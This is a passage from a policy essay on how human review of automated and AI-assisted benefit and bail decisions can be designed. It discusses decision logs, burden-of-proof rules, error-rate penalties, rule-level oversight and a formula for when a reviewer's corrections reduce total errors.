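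A much smaller log might be acceptable, recording only when the judge entered a provisional result and when the software produced its draft. The court could keep this log sealed unless a party had specific grounds for suspicion, such as the chatbot's phrase in the Esquel judgment. In that case, the log would have helped show whether the judge had decided first, without exposing his reasoning. But a judge could still enter a careless guess to get an early timestamp.

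Logs would help most if the law also changed the burden of proof. At present a claimant usually has to show that no official considered her case, although the agency holds the evidence. The law could instead follow EU discrimination law, under which a worker who establishes facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden to the employer. Similarly, if a claimant showed that an official had approved 60 refusals in an hour, the agency could have to prove that the official considered her case. A signed statement from the official should not be enough proof, because the agency would soon include one with every refusal.

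The law can make a decision invalid if the agency fails to review it properly. This gives the agency a reason to take review seriously, but a claimant gains little from having a refusal declared invalid if she then waits months for a new decision. The law could require provisional payments in the meantime and let only the claimant challenge the decision, so that nobody loses a benefit because an official approved it carelessly. The office has time to reconsider 400 unread refusals, which would take 96 hours. Larger failures are far more expensive to correct. Australia agreed in 2020 to refund A$721 million for 470,000 welfare debts, many of them automated, after conceding that it couldn't lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone. People who had never complained got their money back, but some had waited years.

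Another approach is to penalise the agency for its total errors. Under a 2025 US law, states whose food-assistance payments have an error rate of 6 percent or more are due to start paying part of the benefit costs in October 2027. The states can choose how to reduce errors, with or without human review. But the rate covers only households that receive benefits. Wrongly refusing a family doesn't raise a state's error rate, so the penalty could encourage refusals. A similar penalty for AI-assisted decisions should count wrongful refusals too.

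### Reserving goals instead of cases

Humans could also stop approving individual cases and decide only the goals and general rules. For disability benefits, officials would decide what counts as a disability, how much evidence a claimant needs and how many wrongful refusals are tolerable, and software would apply those decisions to each claim. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, provided they can still change their goals and see whether the system is meeting them.

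US disability benefits provide a partial precedent. Since 1978 the Social Security Administration has used a published table to determine whether jobs exist for people of a given age, education, work experience and physical capacity. Before that, it called experts to testify in individual cases. The Supreme Court upheld the table in 1983, but claimants still got a hearing about their own abilities and could argue that the table didn't fit them.

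This makes good use of human attention, because one hour spent on a rule can affect thousands of claims. It also allows public debate if the rules are published. Poland's ministry also set the general rule for its profiles, but kept the formula secret.

The person affected loses someone who can notice that her case is unlike the ones the rule-makers imagined. Baum and Laux point out that people who set limits in advance shape the whole process but can't correct a particular decision as it happens. A right to ask for a human reviewer would restore some of that protection. If 5 percent of claimants used it, the 20 reviewers would have nearly five hours for each. But they would have no time left to review a random sample, and claimants who didn't know they could ask would get no human review.

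### When more intervention means more mistakes

These measures could make decisions worse if the machine is better than the people checking it. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for doctors without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

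Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that a reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct recommendations that she spoils. She improves the results only if

ce > s(1 − e).

If 5 percent of the software's recommendations are wrong and the reviewer corrects 60 percent of those, she must spoil fewer than 3.2 percent of the correct ones to reduce the total number of errors. If the software improves until only 1 percent are wrong, the limit falls to 0.6 percent. A reviewer who once reduced errors can therefore start adding to them as the software improves, even if she is as good at her job as before.

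This is a good reason not to reward overrides, but a weaker one against measures that help reviewers tell good recommendations from bad. The office can estimate c from planted errors and s from its random sample. If its reviewers fail the test, the office can let them refer doubtful claims to a colleague instead of changing the result themselves, or move them to auditing and rule-making.

A law could also let reviewers overturn the machine's refusals but not its approvals. Their mistakes would then cost the office money, but no claimant would lose a benefit because a human wrongly overruled the machine. This would be riskier for bail, where a person released by mistake can injure someone who had no part in the case.
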